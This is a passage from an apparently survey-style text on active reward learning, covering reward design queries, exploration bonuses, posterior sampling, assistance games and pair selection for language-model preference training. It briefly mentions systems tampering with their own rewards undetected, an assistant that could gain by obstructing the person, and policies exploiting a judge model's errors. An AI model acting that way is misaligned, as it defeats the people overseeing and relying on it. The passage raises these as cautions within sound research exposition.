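A simulated designer answered all the questions, using the same formula and the same β that the method assumed. Real designers might make very different mistakes. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that no choice of reward functions can reveal the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks. If all the training flights left in the morning, no question about them could show whether Alice minds flying overnight.

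### Choosing the environment too

The remedy is to ask about other environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) puts the same set of reward functions to the designer in several environments and collects a separate answer for each. In a simulated grid world, active inverse reward design (AIRD) with one environment came close to the best behavior after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward function. Asking one question in ten environments, for ten answers in total, was enough to identify it. When new features appeared gradually, it took about 40 answers. Asking for a single answer covering all the environments did not work, because one function can be the best in some environments and the worst in others.

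While the reward function is still uncertain, Liampas's agent plans cautiously by subtracting the variance of the candidates' rewards from their average. This made its rewards more predictable but much lower, and the agent sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal.

Designers usually discover a reward function's failures by accident, sometimes after the system is already in use. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program search for environments in which the designer's current reward function might fail. The program proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain, and the designer revises the function to work there. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane, this method improved behavior in new environments more quickly.

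CRED combines the search for an environment with the search for two behaviors to compare. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, represent the reward as a weighted sum of features and find each question as follows:

1. The program proposes an environment, for example by changing the surfaces of some streets on a map.
2. It draws many sets of weights from the posterior and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another.
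3. For each of these candidates, it plans the best trajectory in the proposed environment.
4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories and keeps the best pair.
5. A Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict how informative other environments would be. The upper confidence bound rule, which the gambler used for levers, picks the next environment to try.

After a fixed number of tries, the person sees the most informative pair of trajectories and chooses between them. Planning for several candidates helps because planning for only the average one tends to produce two versions of the same route. Changing the environment also helps, since different candidates can share a best route in a given environment, as both did in the lawn example before the roadworks.

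Tung and colleagues tested CRED on landing a spacecraft in wind, carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for coffee and 0.906 for delivery. The correlation passed 0.95 within 4 questions in the landing task and 10 in the coffee task. A method that planned for the average candidate in a fixed environment leveled off around 0.6. Removing either of CRED's two parts made learning slower or less accurate.

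Trying the same number of environments at random usually gave worse results than the guided search. The exception was the delivery task, where random routes in random environments were competitive. Those routes did not have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features.

The researchers then compared three methods with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method.

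| | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Average candidate in a fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the true reward, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Median correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's accuracy advantages were all statistically significant except over random trajectories in the coffee task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. However, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. The study therefore shows that people can apply a given preference to imagined scenes, which is easier than working out what they themselves want.

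### The cost of planning and the limits of judgment

AIRD can do its planning in advance. In the main tests of discrete queries, it computed the behavior for a pool of 100 reward functions once and reused the results for every question. CRED can't do this, because the best trajectory for a candidate changes with the environment. With 30 environments and 10 candidates in each, a single question would take 300 plans. That is manageable for routes on a small map, but much less so when each plan requires training a new policy.

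The search also gets harder as more of the environment can change. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, used an earlier version of CRED on a 15-by-15 grid where every square could have a different terrain. Searching over 225 settings was inefficient, so they trained a network to describe each grid with fewer numbers and searched over those. They also assumed that the relevant features are known and that the true reward function is the same in every environment. The second assumption fails if the owner accepts wheel marks on an imagined lawn but not on the real one, and then even a well-chosen question will teach the robot the wrong preference.

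It is also unclear how well people can judge reward functions. Liampas notes that a list of weights is very hard to evaluate, and that designers don't know the true reward function either. Mindermann and colleagues suggest showing the behavior that each function leads to, which should be easier to understand than random behavior because it pursues some goal. The ease ratings in the CRED study are consistent with this, but none of these experiments tested whether designers choose reliably between reward functions.

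Showing people the behavior helps only if they can see what is wrong with it. The contractors in the apple experiment could recognize the edge of a platform. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't recognize, and people would give a clip of such behavior a good score whether it was real or imagined.

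## Letting reward uncertainty steer what the agent does

A robot arm learning to open a drawer may need thousands of attempts before it does anything on which the candidate reward functions disagree, and until then it has nothing useful to show people. Several methods therefore use uncertainty about the reward to choose what the agent does as well as what it asks people.

### A bonus for disagreement

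Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RUNE, which gives the agent extra reward wherever its reward models disagree. It trains an ensemble of three reward models on the same answers. At training step t, the agent receives:

total reward = average prediction + βₜ · standard deviation of the predictions

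βₜ = β₀ · (1 − ρ)ᵗ

The weight on the uncertainty bonus starts at β₀ = 0.05 and decays at a rate ρ that the researchers tuned. At ρ = 0.0001, the weight halves about every 7,000 steps, so the agent gradually stops seeking uncertainty and seeks only a high average predicted reward. The predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the bonus below 0.06 per step, so the bonus matters mainly when two actions have similar average predictions.

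A novelty bonus, by contrast, does not depend on how uncertain a state's reward is. Suppose the delivery robot has driven a gravel track once, and all three reward models give the track the same low reward. A novelty bonus would encourage the robot to go back, but RUNE would not. If the robot has passed the edge of the lawn a hundred times but the owner has never judged it, the novelty bonus there has almost disappeared, while the reward models may still disagree. If they do, RUNE keeps producing clips of the lawn's edge until the owner has compared some of them.

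Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks, where a program used the true reward to answer every comparison correctly. They added the bonus to PEBBLE, an earlier method in which the agent first seeks varied states without any reward and then learns from comparisons. They also tried three bonuses based on the environment, which rewarded the agent for visiting varied states, reaching states where several models of the environment disagreed, or reaching states that one such model predicted badly. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more on every task. The table shows the final success rates with the smaller of the two question budgets they tried.

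| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Close a window | 500 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Each figure averages only five runs, and some of the differences are unreliable. PEBBLE's 0.80 success rate at closing a door has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Still, the bonus raised the average success rate in all six tasks. It also raised a second learning algorithm's success rate at pressing a button from 0.35 to 0.51 with 10,000 comparisons. On the door-opening task, the reward function learned with RUNE was closer to the true one by EPIC distance, so the bonus seems to have improved the reward model as well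 as the agent's control of the arm.

### Acting on sampled reward functions

Thompson sampling needs no bonus, because the random draws already produce varied behavior. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to comparisons. Their agent keeps one posterior over how the environment works and another over the reward function, and repeats these steps:

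1. Draw a model of the environment and a reward function from the posteriors, and compute the best policy for that pair.
2. Independently draw a second pair and compute its best policy.
3. Run both policies and ask the person which trajectory was better.
4. Update the environment posterior with the observed movements and the reward posterior with the answer.

With the delivery robot's original three candidates, R1 to R3, each draw selects the lawn, the path or the road with probability 1/3. The robot learns about the reward from the owner's answer only when the two drives use different routes, which happens two times out of three. Once the owner says that the path is better than the lawn, only R2 and R3 remain, so the robot never tries the lawn again. When a single candidate remains, both draws always agree and exploration stops without a decay schedule.

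This exploration lowers the average reward while all three candidates are equally likely. A randomly drawn route earns an average of 1.33 per delivery, compared with 1.67 for always taking the path. Novoseller and colleagues count this loss for both drives because they assume that a real-world trial is as burdensome as a question. Many deep-learning methods assume that the agent can easily practice in a simulator between questions.

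The method also has to work out which parts of a trajectory earned the person's approval. It counts how often each trajectory takes each action in each state, subtracts one set of counts from the other, and fits a linear model from these differences to the person's answers. Anything both trajectories do equally often cancels out, so if both drives pass through the garden gate once, the answer gives no information about the gate. The agent therefore learns only from the difference between the two trajectories, even though it loses reward over the whole of both.

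Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall over T steps eventually grows at a rate of at most:

S · √(2·A·T·log A)

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The average shortfall per step is this total divided by T, so it halves when the agent's experience quadruples. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the difference in reward rather than following the Bradley-Terry curve.

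The researchers tested the method on three small simulated problems, running each algorithm 100 times. The first, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions. An agent quickly finds a small reward by always choosing one action, but it can earn far more by always choosing the other. The second problem used random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, and in the third an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The method clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm that explored by taking random actions, and it was competitive with a Thompson sampling agent that received the true numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, it usually did better when the simulated answers were slightly noisy than when they were almost perfect, because the noise made it easier for the agent to leave the small reward.

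Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) extends this approach by starting with a log of existing comparisons, as is common with language and image models. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the agent uses that log to build its starting posteriors, then runs two sampled policies per episode as before. At the end, it uses the policy that is best under the most probable environment and reward function. Only this final policy counts, so the agent can produce poor trajectories along the way without penalty.

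How much the log should influence the starting posteriors depends on the rater, whom PSPL describes with two numbers. The first, β, measures how consistently raters choose the option they believe is better, with β = 0 meaning they choose at random. The second, λ, measures how well they know the true reward function. Their estimates of the reward weights differ from the true weights by random errors with a standard deviation of 1/λ. More answers from the same rater average out inconsistent choices, but they can't correct that rater's mistaken estimates of the weights.

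The bound on the final policy's shortfall halves when the number of online episodes quadruples, and it falls much faster as the log grows if the rater is good. In tests on RiverSwim and the valley car, PSPL's final policy had a smaller shortfall than those of the 2019 method and an algorithm based on optimism. The comparison with the optimistic algorithm was uneven because that algorithm could not use the log. Regret fell as either measure of the rater's competence rose, and with enough logged comparisons even a mediocre rater helped a lot.

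The exact posteriors are too hard to compute in practice, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate a draw from them. They randomly leave out about a quarter of the online comparisons and 40% of the logged ones, add noise to the prior, and fit the most probable reward function to the remaining data. Repeating this with new random choices gives another draw. The approximation also worked on image generation, where it reached higher final rewards than the 2019 method on example prompts from a dataset of over 500,000 human preferences. But it requires known or estimated values of β and λ.

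### Keeping several agents

A single agent tends to settle on one way of behaving, and after that its clips look alike. People struggle to tell them apart and answer inconsistently, so the reward model learns little from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this by comparing the current policy with a second one supplied in advance. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains the alternatives as well, using a population of three agents.

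One agent, the reference, simply maximizes the learned reward. Each of the others receives an extra term:

objective for agent i = learned return + λ · log q(i | trajectory)

Here q is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to agent i given the trajectory. The logarithm is 0 when q is 1, and about −1.1 when the discriminator assigns equal probability to each of three agents. The term therefore rewards agents for behaving in distinguishable ways. It applies only while an agent's learned return is at least about 90% of the reference's, which discourages behavior that is different but useless.

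The person compares clips from different agents. After each round of answers, the program copies the reference agent's networks to the other agents and switches off the diversity term for about 5,000 steps. All the agents adapt to the new reward model before spreading out again.

To test whether this makes questions easier, Driss and colleagues simulated a person who answers at random when two clips have similar true returns. In a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, they set the threshold for "similar" at 10%. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA, a method that asks about the current policy's recent behavior, and 350 for PEBBLE. When the simulated person could always tell the clips apart, PB² and QPA did about equally well, so PB²'s advantage came mainly from asking about clips that were easier to distinguish.

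The results were less consistent in two navigation tasks with very few questions. Higher returns are better in both.

| Task and number of questions | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Open plane, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² came last in the maze after 8 questions and first after 20. RUNE, which had improved on PEBBLE in all the robot-arm tasks, did worse than PEBBLE after 4 questions on the plane and after 20 in the maze. This may be partly because three reward models trained on a handful of answers estimate uncertainty poorly. With five runs per method and large variation between runs, the table can't establish a general ranking.

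In one navigation run, the first four answers led both PB² and QPA to favor the upper-left region, which was not the best. After 20 answers, QPA was still there, while one of the PB² agents had found a way to the high-reward region. PB² takes more computation because it trains three policies instead of one. With only about ten answers per round, a larger population would also spread the questions more thinly, so Driss and colleagues kept theirs small.

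### Exploring first and asking later

The methods so far alternate between acting and asking, so a person has to be available throughout training. An agent can instead explore the whole environment first, without any reward, and ask all its questions afterwards.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, give such a method for rewards that are either 0 or 1. In the first phase, the agent earns only a bonus for trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know well. It records where it goes. In the second phase, a program picks state-action pairs from the recordings for a person to label "good" or "bad". It chooses each pair as follows:

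score of a pair = largest disagreement about it between two candidates that nearly agree on all the pairs chosen so far

The scores don't depend on the answers, so the program can choose all its questions in advance and the person can answer them in a single session. The agent then fits a reward function to the labels and plans a policy from the recordings, without acting in the environment again.

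Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is at most proportional to:

H · d² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures how complex the possible reward functions are. Δ is how far the person's chance of labeling any given pair correctly exceeds 50%. Someone with at least an 80% chance has a margin of 0.3, while someone with a 60% chance has a margin of 0.1 and would need to give nine times as many labels.

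This formula doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the desired quality of the final policy. The desired quality doesn't matter because the rewards are only 0 or 1. Once the agent has enough labels to place each recorded pair on the correct side, its reward function is exactly right for those pairs. Halving the final policy's allowed shortfall roughly quadruples the number of exploratory episodes but leaves the number of labels unchanged.

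In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when the program did not choose its questions. In another setting, it needed about 2,000 steps in the environment but only 150 labels to come within 0.01.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for comparisons between whole trajectories, with rewards that can take any value. They describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Their agent first learns a model of the environment. It then looks for pairs of policies whose average features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs each policy to produce a trajectory. If earlier pairs differed only in travel time, the next pair might differ in how much of the lawn the robot crosses. After the agent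 has collected all the pairs, people compare the two trajectories in each one.

An earlier algorithm, which asked people for answers throughout training, had a bound proportional to (S²·A·d + κ²·d²) / ε² for both trajectories and answers. Here d is the number of features, ε is the allowed shortfall and κ is large when people's choices reveal little about the size of reward differences. Zhan and colleagues' method has the same bound for trajectories, but the bound for answers is only:

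κ² · d² / ε²

With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 features and κ = 10, the environment's part of the first bound is 500,000 and the reward's part is 10,000. Separating the phases removes the larger part from the human workload. Unlike Kong and Yang's bound, this bound still grows as the allowed shortfall shrinks, because the agent must estimate the weights more precisely.

Exploring first also lets one set of recordings serve many tasks, since the agent can ask a new person about the same recordings. The disadvantage is that the agent has no information about the reward while it explores, so it explores places that the first few answers would have shown to be irrelevant.

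### When asking is one of the agent's actions

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent decides when to ask the person a question by the same calculation it uses to choose its other actions, rather than by a fixed procedure as in the methods above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

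The assistant treats the unknown reward function as a part of the world that it can't see, like a card lying face down. If we fix how the person behaves, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a planning problem in which some of the state is hidden. It keeps a posterior over the reward functions and updates it with everything the person does, not only with answers to questions. Asking, waiting, watching and working are then all actions, and the assistant picks whichever leads to the highest expected reward. A question is worth asking if:

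expected reward of the best plan after the answer − expected reward of the best plan without it > cost of asking

For the delivery robot with three candidates, asking "Lawn or path?" raises the expected reward of one delivery from 1.67 to 2. For a single delivery, the robot should ask if the burden on the owner is less than 0.33 units of reward. A question that could not change any later action has no value, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the reward function.

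Shah, Freire and colleagues illustrate this in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* with a robot that bakes a pie for a person, Alice. The robot doesn't know which filling Alice wants, and she is busy. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough first and finds out about the filling when she is available. A system that had to learn the full reward function before acting would do nothing until then.

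In a second version, Alice wants apple pie, but the apples may contain worms. If they do, the robot must throw them away, and it doesn't know whether Alice wants them in the compost or the trash. Suppose the chance of worms is 20%, asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05, and choosing the wrong bin reduces it by 1. If the robot always guesses, it loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 on average. If it asks before it starts, it always loses 0.05. If it asks only when it finds worms, it loses 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on average. The best plan is therefore to ask only after finding worms, which means the robot doesn't need to ask 80% of the time.

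Such planning also avoids the short-sightedness of greedy questions, but the plans are very hard to compute. The best action depends on the assistant's current posterior, each response from the person leads to a different posterior, and a complete plan must include an action for each one. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible responses, there are 100 possibilities for each step and 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten steps. No known method solves every problem of this type efficiently. For years, researchers therefore studied only tiny assistance games, with around ten or fewer possible reward functions.

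Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, found an approximate solution for a much larger game. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

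PPO, a standard algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

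AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing actions. It trains a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and chooses the most promising one. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

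The method depends on training with a realistic simulated person. Simulated people who only maximized the reward completed at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Simulated people who only imitated recordings of real people completed at most about 41%. Combining imitation with planning came closest, at 75%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used this combination to train their final assistant.

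They then tested this assistant with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

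This shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a person does, but it doesn't test how an assistant chooses questions, because this one could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but did not build, a version for language models in which each message counts as an action, so the assistant would weigh a clarifying question directly against an immediate answer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistant that interacts repeatedly with a person and sees what they do but not the information they act on.

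### Feedback that guides only exploration

All these methods use people's feedback to work out what the agent should achieve, so errors in the feedback can affect its final behavior. Human-guided exploration (HuGE), introduced in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023), uses comparisons only to decide where the agent should explore.

In HuGE, the agent must reach a known goal, such as a drawer being open. People look at two states the agent has reached and say which is closer to the goal. A model trained on these answers picks a promising state, and the agent returns to it and explores at random from there. The policy learns separately, by imitating the agent's own past trajectories. If a trajectory ended with the drawer half open, it becomes an example of how to open a drawer halfway, whatever the agent was trying to do.

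A wrong answer can therefore send the agent to an unhelpful place and waste time, but it doesn't change what the policy learns to do. This makes HuGE suitable for occasional answers from non-experts. However, somebody must already know the goal. HuGE could guide the delivery robot to the front door, but it has no reward function to record that the owner dislikes tracks on the lawn.

### Trying uncertain behavior in the real world

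In a simulator, a bad experiment wastes only computing time, but a real robot can break things. Suppose the delivery robot could take a shortcut through the garden pond. With probability 0.9 the pond is harmless and the shortcut gains 1 point compared with the path, but with probability 0.1 the owner loses an expensive robot, which counts as −100 points. The average is −9.1, so the robot should stay out of the pond unless it learns more.

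The methods handle this case differently. Thompson sampling treats one draw as true, and the pond is harmless in 90% of draws. With two independent draws, as in the method of Novoseller and colleagues, the robot has a 99% chance of driving into the pond at least once before the owner gives any answer. Full optimism would certainly send it there. RUNE would not, because its bonus is only 5% of the reward's standard deviation of 30.3, which is too little to outweigh the average reward. With a weight above about 0.3, RUNE would send it there too.

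Knowing whether the shortcut is safe is worth 0.9 on average, because the robot would then take it only if it were safe. A robot that can ask should therefore do so whenever asking reduces its reward by less than 0.9.

The guarantees for posterior sampling and the two-phase methods don't address this danger. They assume that each episode starts afresh, so a disaster can lose at most one episode's reward. That assumption fails for a robot that ends up at the bottom of a pond. Exploring without a reward is particularly risky, because the agent deliberately tries unfamiliar actions before anyone has said which ones are unacceptable. The diversity threshold in PB² offers little protection, because it depends on the learned reward, which may be wrong in the very places nobody has judged.

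As a precaution, an agent can explore only in a simulator, ask about imagined behavior as ReQueST does, or learn from existing recordings. Kong and Yang give a version of their method that learns from recordings and plans pessimistically, lowering the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in them. The agent takes no risks to gather data, but it can't discover a good behavior that the recordings lack. Even an assistant that weighs every risk is safe only if its candidate reward functions account for the real danger. If none of them reflects that the pond could destroy the robot, the shortcut looks like a certain gain of 1 point, and the robot has no reason to ask.

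## Choosing response pairs for language models

For language models, exploration mostly means choosing which two responses a rater compares. A model can write a hundred responses to a prompt with no effect on the world, whereas a robot has to move before people can judge what it did. When the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, there is little state exploration left to do.

Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and 100 responses make 4,950. Some methods change the training objective so that the policy generates a wider range of responses, while simpler methods choose among the responses it already generates.

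### Four ways to choose a pair

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported the first large savings from choosing pairs deliberately. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to write the responses, and compared four methods:

- Passive sampling, the usual practice, has the model write two responses and asks about those.
- Boltzmann exploration uses one reward model. It picks two of 100 responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/τ). A low temperature τ concentrates the choice on the highest predicted rewards.
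- Infomax uses an ensemble of ten reward models. Each one predicts the probability that the rater will choose the first response in a pair, and infomax picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model from the same kind of ensemble and takes the response it scores highest. It then keeps drawing until another reward model gives a different top response, and asks the rater to compare the two.

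Suppose seven of the ten reward models score response A highest and the other three score B highest. Double Thompson sampling almost always compares A with B. Infomax may instead compare two mediocre responses if the reward models disagree more about those. The delivery robot example involved the same choice between learning the whole reward function and learning which route was best.

The researchers simulated the rater with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. Its answers were noisy. Two answers to the same question matched about 62% of the time, as they would for a rater who picks the favored response three times out of four. The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed throughout. To test each method, the researchers had it write 100 responses to a new prompt, selected the one with the highest learned reward, and measured how often the simulated rater preferred that response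 to a single ordinary one.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept choosing responses that earlier comparisons had shown to be poor.

Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it also fell well short of double Thompson sampling. For example, on one test prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but at some point both methods' reward models predicted that the second would win. The margin of error of the ensemble used for double Thompson sampling still included the right answer, and further comparisons corrected its prediction. The single reward model used for Boltzmann exploration kept predicting the wrong winner.

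### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended this work at Google DeepMind by training the language model too. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned to imitate example responses. Their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other topics. The full method works through the prompts in batches of 64:

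1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the rater's choice for every pair.
3. The rater compares the pair for which the predicted choice probability has the highest variance across the ensemble.
4. The program updates the reward models with the answers, and then updates the policy using the new reward estimates.

The ensemble is an epistemic neural network. Its members share the layers of one large model and differ only in small networks on top, which increase the parameter count by less than 5%. Each member combines a network that learns from the answers with another whose random weights never change. The fixed networks help keep the members' predictions different where data is scarce.

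The variance rule is the same as infomax. For example, suppose three reward models judge two pairs of responses. One pair is a short and a long answer to the same question, and the other is a correct answer and one full of errors.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of short answer minus long answer | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Probability that the rater chooses the short answer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
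| Reward of correct answer minus faulty answer | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Probability that the rater chooses the correct answer | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the first pair's choice probabilities, it is:

[(0.88 − 0.50)² + (0.50 − 0.50)² + (0.12 − 0.50)²] / 3 ≈ 0.10

The three models disagree equally about the size of the reward difference in both pairs. But they all predict that the rater will choose the correct answer over the faulty one, so asking the rater to compare those two would reveal little. The rule therefore picks the short and long answers. Information gain is also higher for this pair, at 0.32 bits compared with 0.02 for the other. Both methods give identical responses a score of zero.

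One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which would have the rater choose between two different answers.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods, which update the policy as the answers arrive, tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. When the program compares response Y with response Y′, the reward model gives a probability p that Y would win. Training then raises or lowers the policy's probability of writing Y in proportion to:

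signal = p − 1/2 + ε

The small positive number ε is the affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7, the signals without it are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Training still makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, but the two signals now add up to +0.1 instead of 0, so on balance training reinforces what the policy already writes.

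This may help because lowering the probability of one response must raise that of others, possibly including text that no rater has judged. Two other remedies, lowering the learning rate and going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results than the nudge. Training also penalizes the policy for moving too far from a running average of its recent versions.

### The measured gain and the projected gain

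The full method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses to be compared, and the policy trains only after the reward model is finished. The measured gain is more than tenfold, but it comes from several changes combined.

Asghari and colleagues also tested an online method that shows the rater two of the 16 responses, chosen at random. It updates the reward model and the policy after every batch and includes the nudge. This method did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved the results further. The tenfold figure applies to the combination of online updating, the nudge and pair selection, so it can't be credited to pair selection alone.

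The offline and online training methods being compared differ in how they choose response pairs, as well as in timing. The offline method trains its policy on random pairs of responses. The online methods also use the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which gives the policy clearer contrasts without extra work for the rater.

The 1,000-fold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants:

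win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

They extend both curves and predict that their method would do as well with 1 million comparisons as offline training would with 1 billion. The offline data stop at 200,000 comparisons, so the prediction extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

The projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. The full method's comparisons increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, while the offline method's increase 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. For these increases to have the same effect, the full method's exponent b must be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If it were only twice as large, the projected gain would be 500-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, which under the Bradley-Terry model would require the policy's advantage in reward to grow without limit.

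A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, took the place of human raters in this experiment. It was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter learner, so its preferences could be more complex than the learner's model of them. But its choices followed exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the learner assumed, and real people's choices don't. It also judged the final test, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have appeared to improve.

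### How far to trust the uncertainty estimates

Choosing pairs by disagreement works only if the reward models disagree where they are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that they often did not. The study used a dataset of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Its program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one that seemed most useful, until it had 4,096 answers.

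None of the three rules tested for choosing response pairs produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random. One rule picked the pair whose comparison outcome was hardest to predict, one picked the pair with the most variance across the ensemble, and one used Thompson sampling.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it to answer in place of people, so they knew the true choice probabilities. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed more where its predictions were worse. The correlation was about 0.25 with three reward models and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

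The ensemble's overall probabilities were still well calibrated. For example, summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But calibration doesn't separate raters' inconsistency from missing data, so a rule that selects pairs with unpredictable answers has the same weakness as volume removal.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained language model. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but the ensemble's members then tend to share errors. They suggested training several language models from scratch, and estimated from the trend that an ensemble with thousands of members might also be good enough.

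After 40,000 comparisons, Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble predicted single answers about as well as one reward model did, but it was much better at predicting two answers jointly. Joint predictions can separate missing knowledge from noise, so this is evidence that the ensemble's disagreement reflected missing knowledge.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model.
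- An ensemble that also adjusts the language model's own layers, using a small set of extra parameters for each member.
- A single trained policy that randomly switches off parts of its last layer, which gives a slightly different reward each time.
- A Bayesian last layer.

Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

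The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-judged responses. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. Increasing the model's size helped less and less, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

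These tests measured only the quality of the estimates. They did not use the estimates to choose comparisons or train a policy, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean people would have to answer fewer questions.

### When random pairs do as well

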